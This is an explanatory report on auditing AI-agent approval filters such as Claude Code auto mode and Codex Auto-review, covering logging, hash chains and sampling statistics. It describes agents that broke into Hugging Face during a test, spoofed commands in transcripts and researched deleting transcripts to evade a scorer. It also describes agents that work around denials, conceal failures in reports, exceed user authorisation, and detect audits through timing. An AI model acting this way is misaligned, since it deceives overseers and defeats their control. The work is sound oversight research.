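# Auditing automated AI decision filters after deployment

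## What is an automated decision filter, and what does an audit of one measure?

An automated decision filter approves or denies each proposed action before it takes effect, without asking a person each time. Banks use such filters on card payments. The best-documented ones today screen the actions of coding agents, which are AI models that do programming work by running commands and calling software tools on a user's computer.

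*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a user who tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository. Some exist only on the user's machine (local), and others are on a server that colleagues share (remote). The agent lists the remote branches, builds a pattern that matches the old ones and issues a command to delete them. A second AI model must allow or deny the command before it runs. Anthropic says the second model should deny it because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

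An audit of such a filter is a planned check, after deployment, of whether its decisions were right and how often they were wrong. People can debate a single case, such as the branch deletion, on its merits, but an auditor needs counts to say how often a filter errs. Those counts depend heavily on which actions reach the filter and what information comes with them.

### Claude Code auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Users approve 97% of those prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, a second model that only allows or blocks actions. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless configured otherwise.

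Many actions never get as far as the classifier. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, gives a fixed order:

1. Claude Code compares the action with the allow, ask and deny rules in the user's or the organisation's settings. A matching rule normally settles the question on the spot.
2. If no rule matches, read-only actions and edits to files in the project's working directory go ahead without review.
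3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason (in most sessions just the name of the rule that matched) and can look for another way.

Writes to certain protected files go to the classifier even where an allow rule or the exemption for project files would otherwise let them through. Claude Code also suspends allow rules that would permit arbitrary code, such as one covering every command that starts with `python`. It keeps narrow rules like `npm test`, but according to Anthropic's *Auto mode config*, a narrow rule can still let a destructive argument through without sending it to the classifier. A setting prevents this by sending almost every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay.

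Deleting remote branches takes a shell command, which goes to the classifier unless the user has written a rule that covers it. The classifier starts with a fast check, in which the model is instructed to err towards blocking and answers with a single yes or no. If the command passes, it runs. If not, the model gets the same input with a different final instruction and reasons step by step before giving a verdict. The command is denied only if both checks block it. When Anthropic tried this at launch on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, the fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full sequence blocked 0.4%. The slower check reviews only blocked commands, so it can't catch harmful actions that the fast check missed, and it allows a few that the fast check blocked.

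Claude Code deliberately gives the classifier little more than the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's prose so that the agent's arguments cannot influence the classifier's decision, and it removes tool results because an attacker could plant instructions in web pages and files. In the branch case, the classifier receives the words "clean up old branches" and the delete command, but not the list of branches that the agent was looking at. Anthropic openly accepts this limitation. For example, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Later versions have restored some context. For instance, the classifier now also receives the project's instruction file, and Claude Code runs its own check for uncommitted work before a command that might discard it.

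Approving the same command can be correct in one session and a serious error in another, because the right decision depends as much on what the user typed as on what the agent did. The classifier applies a few hard rules that no request can override. Its softer rules don't apply when the action falls under a listed exception or the user has asked for exactly that action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, but "force-push this branch" does.

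### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced on the user's machine. By default, it can change files only in its workspace and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It needs approval only to go beyond these limits, and Auto-review sends each approval request to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user.

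OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists the actions that trigger a review: a shell command that needs wider permissions, a network request that the sandbox blocked, an edit outside the permitted directories, a call to an outside tool that requires approval, and a visit to a new website. Actions the sandbox already permits are not reviewed. Deleting remote branches requires contacting a server, so our agent would have to request approval under the default settings.

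The reviewing agent sees more than Anthropic's classifier does. It reads a compact transcript of the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls *and* their outputs, and the action awaiting approval. The transcript leaves out only the agent's hidden reasoning. So this reviewer could see the list of branches and whatever the agent had said about them. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer may approve an action that carries little risk, or a risky one that the user has sufficiently authorised.

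It isn't obvious which design is better. More context should help with a question like "are these branches really old?", but it also lets hostile text influence the decision. Anthropic reports that adding the agent's prose and tool results made its classifier worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user authorised. That result comes from one company testing its own model on its own test set, and it may not carry over to Codex.

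After a denial, Codex gets the reasons and an instruction not to reach the same result by a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can overrule a denial for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again. Auto-review is off unless the user or an administrator turns it on.

### From decisions to rates

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and got no review. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Denials made up about 1% of reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. The OpenAI team notes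 that the ratios vary with the task and the sandbox settings, but the general pattern, in which nearly all of the filter's decisions are approvals, affects every later step of an audit.

A denial count doesn't show whether a filter's decisions were correct. Anthropic mentions that at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure alone isn't evidence of that, because a filter that denied actions at random could produce the same 10%. Someone has to check which decisions were right.

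A reference label is the verdict that an audit treats as correct. People usually assign it by carefully reviewing the action against a written policy. Comparing the filter's decision with the label gives one of four outcomes. The filter is correct when it denies a harmful action or allows a harmless one. Allowing a harmful action is a miss (a false negative), and denying a harmless action is a wrongful denial (a false positive).

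OpenAI's snapshot has no such labels, so here are two invented sets of them. Both fit the published totals exactly.

| 720 reviewed actions | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, denied | 6 | 2 |
| Harmful, allowed (miss) | 1 | 18 |
| Harmless, denied (wrongful denial) | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless, allowed | 712 | 695 |
| Miss rate: misses ÷ all harmful actions | 1/7 = 14% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Wrongful-denial rate: wrongful denials ÷ all harmless actions | 1/713 = 0.14% | 5/700 = 0.71% |
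| Share of denials that were wrong | 1/7 = 14% | 5/7 = 71% |

The filter is decent in Case A and close to useless in Case B, but nobody could distinguish the two cases using only the totals of 713 and 7. Most of the difference in the miss rate comes from 17 extra harmful actions among the 713 approvals.

The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. The wrongful-denial rate is the share of harmless actions that the filter denies. The share of denials that were wrong is measured over denials only, and it depends strongly on the base rate, which is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, that every action reaches the filter, and that the filter performs as Anthropic's did in its launch tests, with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% wrongful-denial rate. Of 10,000 actions, 10 are harmful, and the filter stops about 8 of them. It also denies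 about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so roughly five denials in six are wrong. If one action in 100 were harmful, the same filter would be wrong in only about a third of its denials. Auditors rarely know the base rate in advance, so they have to estimate it too.

All of this concerns actions that reach the filter. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that reach it at all. If every action counts as relevant, coverage in OpenAI's snapshot is 7.2%, which sounds alarming but mostly reflects a sandbox doing its job. For safety, the coverage of harmful actions is what counts. Say that in Case A another 5 harmful actions took place inside the sandbox. Then 12 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, a base rate of 0.12%. Seven of the 12 reached the reviewer, so coverage was 58%, and the reviewer stopped 6. Its miss rate is still 14%. The end-to-end miss rate, counted over all harmful actions including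 those the filter never received, is 6 out of 12, or 50%. In general:

end-to-end miss rate = 1 − coverage of harmful actions × (1 − miss rate)

Some reported harm has occurred in sessions that the filter did not cover. When users said that Codex had deleted their files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux traced the deletions most commonly to sessions with full access, no sandbox and no Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

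An auditor also has to choose a unit before counting anything. In auto mode, a chain of commands joined with `&&` is one action. When a feature called Code Mode is on, the classifier judges a whole piece of code once and doesn't review the tool calls inside it separately. Gusto's 10% is a share of sessions, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 1%, which is a share of reviewed actions. Claude Code also refuses an action when the classifier's answer is unreadable or the server's check times out. These denials delay the user, but an auditor should count them separately because no model judged the action harmful.

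The labels depend on a policy, and reasonable policies differ. Trębacz and colleagues report how often Auto-review denied synthetic prompt-injection cases, in which text planted in a file or web page steers the agent. It denied 99.3% of cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or external uploads, but 90.2% across all categories, which also included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say it approved the remaining cases mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. If the researchers were right, some apparent misses were correct approvals and the test's labels were too strict.

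### Why tests before release do not settle the rates

Before release, a tester can generate a thousand attempts to leak data, as Anthropic did, and know the right answer to each. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure safety because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations. An auditor has plenty of real decisions to examine, but they aren't labeled as right or wrong.

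A filter's miss rate on a test set can differ from its miss rate in use, which is the average of its miss rates on each kind of harm, weighted by how much of the harmful traffic each kind makes up. Auto-review missed 9.7% of OpenAI's synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of the prompt injections in the three-attack count. If nine tenths of real harmful actions are overeager and the rest are injections, the overall miss rate is 8.8%. If the proportions are reversed, it is 1.6%, even though the reviewer is the same. This calculation is generous, because it assumes that real overeager actions are as easy to recognise as synthetic ones. Anthropic similarly warns that its red-team miss rate of 7%, measured on attacks that outside testers built to defeat the classifier, is not the miss rate on real traffic.

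The users also change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, and developers had to switch it on. It became the default on the individual Pro and Max plans on 14 August 2026, and later on every plan. People who opt into a preview probably don't write the same instructions, or run the same risks, as people who have never opened the settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also created at least one allow rule for shell commands, and each narrow rule exempts some actions from the classifier's review.

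The models also change. Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. Anthropic now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default when Claude Code itself sends the review requests, but users can substitute another model, and in many sessions Anthropic's server does the reviewing instead. Codex's reviewer is harder to identify. On 30 April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues named it as GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a code change two weeks earlier that replaced the name `gpt-5.4` with the label `codex-auto-review`. When a user asked on OpenAI's community forum which model this was, the reply gave only the label (*What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*). OpenAI could change the model under such a label without any visible change in a customer's records. The agent being reviewed also changes with each new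 release, and so do the actions the filter has to judge.

The rules may be the most awkward part to audit, since changing them changes what counts as an error. At launch, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to the main branch among the actions auto mode blocks. The current documentation allows a push to any branch of the working repository, including the default branch, subject to checks on the content and on branches named for deployment. An auditor using the launch policy would score thousands of ordinary pushes as misses. Anthropic also changed what happens after repeated denials when no user is present. The program originally shut down, but now the agent keeps working without the blocked action and is free to try something else. OpenAI has changed which actions get a checkpoint. In August 2026, Vaughan (2026) reported in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI had retired a Codex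 setting that gave users a checkpoint even for writes inside the sandbox.

These changes come quickly. Between checks in August and November 2026, Claude Code's documentation index gained 41 pages and lost 29, bringing it to 203 (Soldani, 2026, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*).

Both companies monitor their filters in use. OpenAI tracks how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often Auto-review approves, how much delay it adds, how often users overrule it, and which commands it frequently has to review. These are good measures of friction, and the overrides may indicate wrongful denials. But none of them measures the miss rate, which can only be found by going back through the approvals.

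Filters outside software raise the same problem. Banks that block card payments, agencies that stop benefit claims and insurers that refuse to pay for treatments all make denials that people may contest and approvals that few people will look at again. In each case, nobody can observe what would have happened if a blocked action had gone ahead.

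## What must the logs contain, and how are they read?

An auditor usually looks at a decision days or months after the filter made it. By then the files have changed, and the developer may not remember what they meant by "old branches". Anything the system didn't record at the time is probably gone. Whoever designs the log therefore decides which questions an audit can answer, often before anyone has planned one.

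### The decision record

Suppose the filter allowed the branch deletion described earlier, and a week later a colleague finds that her branch is gone. Seven log fields would help an auditor work out whether the filter was at fault.

| Field | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| The action as executed, with all its arguments | Which branches did the agent delete? "Ran a shell command" fits a harmless test run equally well. |
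| The exact input the filter received | Did the filter judge badly, or did it lack the fact that mattered? |
| The verdict and the reason | Which rule did the filter apply? Did a model judge the action at all, or did the check time out? |
| The model and policy versions | Was this an error under the rules in force that day? Did such errors begin with an update? |
| The user's instructions | Had the user asked for exactly this? |
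| Any later override or retry | Did a denial prevent the action, or only delay it? |
| The outcome | Did the branches really disappear, and could someone restore them? |

The log needs both the full session and the stripped version that Claude Code's classifier reads. An auditor who has only the full session could blame the classifier for ignoring a list of branches that it never received. If the auditor has only the stripped version, they can't check whether the branches were old, because the list is missing from it. A company can save space by storing the session once and regenerating the stripped version when needed, as long as it also keeps every old version of the program that does the stripping.

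Version fields have to identify the exact model that made each decision. If a month of decisions under a label like `codex-auto-review` came from two models, an auditor would unknowingly average their error rates.

A system can also execute a different action from the one its log shows. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what they found. Some agents had worked out how to run one command while the transcript showed another. In one transcript, an agent appears to run `echo REAL; sleep`, which should print "REAL" and then wait. Instead, the output was "SPOOFTEST" and came back at once, because a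 background process had swapped in a hidden command. METR found clear evidence of such spoofing in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

### The Auditable Agents framework

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what an agent system must provide before anyone can defend an audit's verdict. They write the verdict as

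V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which the agent took it, ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record against alteration. Each part depends on a condition of its own:

- Action recoverability (s): the log contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them.
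- Lifecycle coverage (c): the log also contains the retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers around those actions.
- Policy checkability (ν): an auditor can decide from the record whether the action complied.
- Responsibility attribution (r): an auditor can trace the action back through tools and agents to whoever started it.
- Evidence integrity (σ): an auditor can detect later changes to the record.

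Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. For example, a log that records every database call but omits the query has excellent coverage but is of little use. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log separately from the share of required fields kept for each action. A system that logged 99 of 100 calls but kept only three of the ten fields an auditor needs would score 99% on the first measure and 30% on the second.

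Their main example is an office agent that reads customer records and sends an email, after which the recipient complains that it disclosed something it shouldn't have. The full history has five steps:

1. The agent queries the customer records.
2. It tries to send a first email, and a policy check blocks it.
3. It rewrites the email.
4. A person approves the new version.
5. The agent sends it.

Many logs would contain only the first and last steps of a run. An auditor can't use them to tell a clean run from one in which the agent kept rewording a forbidden email until the filter allowed it.

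Suppose an auditor checks the example against two rules. The first requires prior approval for an email based on customer records. The short log contains no approval, but the auditor can't call this a violation, because the log has no place to record approvals. Nian and colleagues write this third result as ⊥, meaning that the question can't be decided from the record. The second rule forbids an agent from resending content that a check has blocked. Adding the approval step to the log settles the first rule but leaves the second at ⊥, since an auditor would need the text of both emails to compare them.

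Their proposition generalises this. If a rule π requires a field that is missing from the records of every step that could help decide π, then π(L) = ⊥, where L is the log. Adding more records of the same kind therefore can't make up for a missing field. For example, a log of a million emails with no approval field does not show whether any of them met the approval rule.

A blank is also ambiguous, because it may mean that no approval took place or that nobody recorded one. Nian and colleagues leave this as an open measurement problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. For a decision filter, the simplest fix would be to write "no review required" whenever an action skips the filter, so that a blank always indicates a fault.

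The framework covers only structural rules, which a program can check mechanically. Claude Code's classifier and Codex's reviewer often decide whether the user authorised an action, and a person checking those decisions still has to interpret the user's words. With a complete record, reviewers can examine the right evidence, but they may still disagree about what it shows.

### What logging costs, and what survives without it

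One of the three kinds of evidence Nian and colleagues offer is an automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. They argue that a project that passes unchecked input to its tools is unlikely to keep trustworthy records either. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan didn't measure logging.

A program named Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a policy and writes a signed record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the delay. Delay is therefore a poor reason to keep sparse logs, but these measurements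 leave out the cost of storage and the much larger cost of having people read the records.

The third is about what an auditor can recover when the logs are missing. Its technique slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern tied to a secret key, and an auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored 21.5–24.5% on agent-level attribution, against 0–4.2% for competing methods. The technique has to be in place before the logs go missing, and it recovers only authorship, so an auditor still can't tell what a filter received or which rule it applied.

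### Tamper-evident logs

Even a complete log is of little use if people or agents can rewrite it to hide things that might embarrass them. Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can edit an entry without a trace. At level 1, the log is append-only, so writers can add entries but can't delete or reorder them. At level 2, the entries form a hash chain, and at level 3, the operator also signs the entries digitally.

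A hash function turns a record of any length into a short number that changes if the record changes. In a hash chain, the system computes each hash from the new record and the previous hash. In a toy version, each record has a code number and the chain starts from 0. For each record, the system multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the code and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97 as the new hash.

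| Record | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run tests: allowed | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. Delete remote branches: allowed | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 32 |
| 3. Push commit: allowed | 30 | 7 × 32 + 30 = 254 | 60 |

Suppose someone changes the second record to "denied", which has code 46. An auditor who recomputes that record's hash gets 33, finds 32 in the log and knows that something has changed. A more careful forger would replace the 32 with 33 and update the third hash to 67. The chain would then be consistent, and only an auditor with a copy of the original final hash, 60, would notice the change. The operator should therefore send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. An auditor can also use that copy to detect the deletion of the last record, which leaves a valid chain ending in 32.

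The toy function is easy to cheat, because code 142 gives the same hash as code 45. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found a practical way to create two different records with the same hash.

A digital signature lets a third party verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. But whoever holds the signing key can still rewrite the chain and sign it again, so the outside copy still matters. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers a hypothetical purchasing agent whose operator edits the log of exceptions afterwards. Under the paper's proposed scheme, any rewrite breaks either the proof that a given record belongs to the log or the proof that today's log extends an earlier one. The paper bases this claim on the scheme's design, not on an experiment.

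These measures can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the branch deletion had never reached the log, the chain would go straight from the tests to the push, with hashes 12 and 17, and pass every check. A record that was false when written would also pass, so a hash chain on the transcripts in the Hugging Face incident would have preserved "SPOOFTEST" unchanged.

To find missing events, an auditor needs a second source that the first system doesn't control. In the branch case, the company's code server may keep its own list of deletions. If a deletion on that list has no matching decision record, either the filter never covered that action or the log failed.

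### Random audits and agents that hide evidence

According to METR, the agents in the Hugging Face incident mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had solved the test. This belief led them to do extensive research on spoofing, editing and deleting transcripts.

Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model a similar problem in a 2026 working paper, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* As Market Business News summarises it, a provider sets an agent's objective and chooses when to inspect its actions. The agent can leave the authorised path, and if it does, it can spend effort hiding what it did. More inspection deters some agents from violating the rules but gives those that still violate them a stronger incentive to hide it.

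An invented example, much cruder than the paper's setting, shows how this can happen. An agent loses 100 if a violation is detected and 3 if it hides all the evidence. Agent A would gain 2 from a violation, and Agent B would gain 10. If the provider audits 1% of actions, the expected penalty is 1, so both agents violate the rules and neither hides the evidence. If it audits 5%, the expected penalty is 5. Agent A would now lose whether or not it hid the evidence, so it complies. Agent B violates the rules and hides the evidence, because that leaves it with 7 instead of 5. Violations have halved and the audits no longer find any, which could easily be mistaken for complete success. Raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't affect Agent B, because there is no evidence left to find. With that penalty, Agent B would comply if it lost more than 10 by hiding the evidence.

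In the Gans and Holden model, rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn before acting whether an audit is coming, and the provider can set a strong enough penalty. This result is theoretical, and deployed agents may not weigh risks and penalties the way the agent in the model does.

Keeping the audit secret can be hard. *Blindfold* (2026) reports tests on a monitor that its own team built, in which an audited action triggered extra work before it took effect, adding a median of 6.8 milliseconds. The agent could read the delay from precise timestamps in its tools' output, and a single observation was enough to tell audited from unaudited runs almost perfectly.

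In another of the team's experiments, an attacker planted text that instructed GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, to skip stealing data if it saw an audit notice. The attack succeeded in 67.6% of cases without the notice and 54.4% with it, so an auditor who looked only at the audited runs would have underestimated the danger. The evidence that agents exploit the time delay is weaker, because the effect was not statistically significant when the team gave a real model the delay as a readable number.

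An auditor of decision logs can avoid this problem by choosing the sample after the agent has acted, when there is nothing left for the agent to detect. An agent that can reach the log could still tamper with it. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the Hugging Face incident mathematically. In the model, the danger arises only when agents expect an audit, can reach the record, and have a chance of tampering with it undetected. If they can't reach the record, a credible audit is safe in the model. This result is also theoretical, but the advice is easy to follow. A system outside the agent's permissions should write and store the log.

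### Reviewing a log, step by step

A log review starts with a question narrow enough that a reviewer would recognise an answer. "Is the filter safe?" is too broad, but a reviewer could ask, "When the filter denies an action, how often does the agent reach the same result another way?" This question matters for both Claude Code and Codex because their agents can continue after a denial. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, including whether the agents had taken active steps to conceal their actions. They also agreed on what to leave out, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

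For the question about workarounds, the natural unit of analysis is one denial plus everything that follows until the task ends. A single action is too small because a workaround takes at least two actions, and a session may be too large because it can contain several denials.

A poor choice of unit can distort a count. The agents in the Hugging Face case communicated through entries in a software cache, and METR received about 1.2 million entries. But the agents had cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Reassembled, the entries came to just over 70,000 messages and files, so counting raw entries would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17. When several agents share a task, the reviewer may first have to join several logs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that no single log captures the whole chain of reasoning in such systems.

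Then someone has to read the raw records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents sometimes write reports that conceal their failures, so the agent's own summary isn't a safe place to start. Checking only the result isn't safe either.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the accepted range and would have passed a check of the output. The researchers found the error only when they retraced the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right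 but methodologically wrong". A filter can also be right by luck, for instance if it blocks a harmful deletion because it misread the name of a folder. A reviewer who compares only verdicts will count that as a success and miss the misreading, which could cause a wrong verdict in the next case.

Logs take a long time to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word log, which would take 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. One reviewer would need about 96 hours to read the logs from 200 such tasks, not counting time to evaluate them.

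After reading a few dozen cases, the reviewer writes a coding scheme, a list of categories defined clearly enough for a second person to apply. For the question about workarounds, four categories might be enough: the agent stopped or asked the user, it took a safer route, it reached the blocked result by other means, or the record doesn't show which of these happened. The reviewer then stops changing the scheme and codes every case, including those used to write it.

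The unsettled cases matter most when the reviewer counts the results. Say the reviewer codes 120 denials and finds 45 in which the agent stopped or asked, 55 in which it took a safer route, 8 workarounds and 12 unsettled cases. The share of workarounds is then between 6.7% (8/120) and 16.7% (20/120). Reading more denials won't close that gap if the same field is missing from them too. Dropping the 12 unsettled cases to get 7.4% (8/108) assumes that they resemble the rest, but an agent hiding a workaround would probably leave an unclear record.

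### What METR had and what it lacked

METR's reviewers had better access than most auditors can expect. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts) and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. But they could not query OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset.

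The first dataset held about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. These are fine for studying how the attack worked, but they can't show what share of the agents on the message board joined in, because agents that stayed out of the attack were less likely to turn up in the search. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts found by searching for the board's name, a set much closer to a full list of participants.

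The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the order of events. A timestamp on every record would have made this unnecessary. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

METR also tested whether its records were complete. The reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it, because most had small gaps. An auditor of a decision filter could do the same with 100 deletions from a server's own records. The check can only find gaps in activity that the board or server recorded, and some of the agents had also communicated elsewhere.

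The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the reviewers had AI models do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

### What administrators receive and what they may read

Companies that use coding agents have far less log data to work with. Since 2025, the documentation for both Claude Code and Codex has described an export through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending activity records to a monitoring system. An administrator has to turn on the export, which covers prompts, tool calls and their results, and whether a call received approval. By default, both programs send each prompt's length but not its text.

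The fields specific to the filter need a separate check because, when Anthropic's server runs the classifier, the customer may never receive the exact input or the model version. Before relying on an export, an administrator can trigger a harmless denial in a test session and see which of the seven fields the export contains.

Withholding prompts protects users, but it removes the field that many of the filter's decisions depend on. An auditor who knows only how many characters the user typed can't tell whether the user asked for a force-push or just for a tidier repository. The proposition in *Auditable Agents* implies that every rule with the exception "unless the user asked for it" is undecidable from such a log.

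Turning on text logging creates a privacy problem, because people paste passwords, customer data and private remarks into prompts. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how a company may collect, keep and redact evidence, rather than as a sixth condition for an audit. A company could keep full text for only a random sample of sessions, replace each secret with a consistent placeholder, let only a few named reviewers read the text, and delete it once they have assigned their labels, unless the law requires keeping it longer.

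Consent affects an audit's results as well as its ethics. If reviewers may read only the sessions of users who agreed, the audit describes only those users, who may be more careful than the rest or have less to hide. The published figures from Anthropic's launch test and OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions have a related weakness, because both used the companies' own staff, whose habits may differ from their customers'.

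Confidentiality can also limit what the public can check. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR included labeled paraphrases of others. METR also stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. An internal audit should mark its redactions too, so that a later reader who finds an empty field can tell whether someone removed the contents or the system never recorded them.

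## How many decisions must be reviewed, and which ones?

Reading a log carefully takes so long that an auditor can usually review only a small part of it. The auditor then has to use that part to estimate how often the filter was wrong in the rest. Rare harms make this difficult, because even a large sample may contain none of them.

### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every decision in the log has the same chance of being selected. An auditor who reviews n approvals sampled this way and finds k harmful ones can estimate that k/n of all approvals are harmful.

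Random sampling works well for common errors. If 10% of a filter's denials are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 denials will usually give a figure between 8% and 12%. But suppose 1 approval in 10,000 is harmful. A filter that approves a million actions a week would then let through about 100 harmful ones a week, yet about nine in ten random samples of 1,000 approvals would contain none. For a 95% chance of finding even one, the auditor would have to review about 30,000 approvals. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

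### When a sample contains no harm

Finding nothing in 1,000 reviews is still informative, because it makes a high rate of harm unlikely. The binomial formula gives the chance of finding exactly k harmful approvals in n random reviews:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here p is the true share of approvals that are harmful, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For k = 0, the formula becomes (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, only about one audit in 23,000 would find no harmful approvals in 1,000 reviews, so the auditor can rule that rate out. If p were 0.1%, 37% of audits would find none, so a rate of 0.1% remains quite possible.

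By convention, auditors rule out any harm rate p that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the limit, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is called the rule of three: if n random reviews turn up no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) calls it very accurate for large n. Even at n = 30, it gives 10%, compared with 9.5% from the exact formula.

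If a review of 1,000 randomly sampled decisions finds no harmful approvals, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is about 0.3%, or 300 in a log of 100,000 decisions. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the log contains about 10. The limit is valid but too loose to distinguish a filter with 10 harmful approvals from one with 200.

An auditor can also use the rule to choose a sample size. To show that fewer than 1 approval in 10,000 is harmful, the auditor needs to review 30,000 approvals and find no harmful ones. One harmful approval raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n, so the same claim would require 47,000 or 63,000 reviews.

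Lawyers have a similar problem when they search a large collection of documents for the ones relevant to a lawsuit. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample of the documents the search didn't select may contain no relevant ones, which misleadingly suggests that the search found everything. Reporting "0 misses in 1,000 approvals" without an upper limit on the miss rate can mislead readers in the same way.

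### When a sample contains some errors

Once errors turn up, the auditor needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The textbook 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, k/n. It relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. With few errors the approximation is poor, and with none the formula gives 0 ± 0, which would mean complete certainty.

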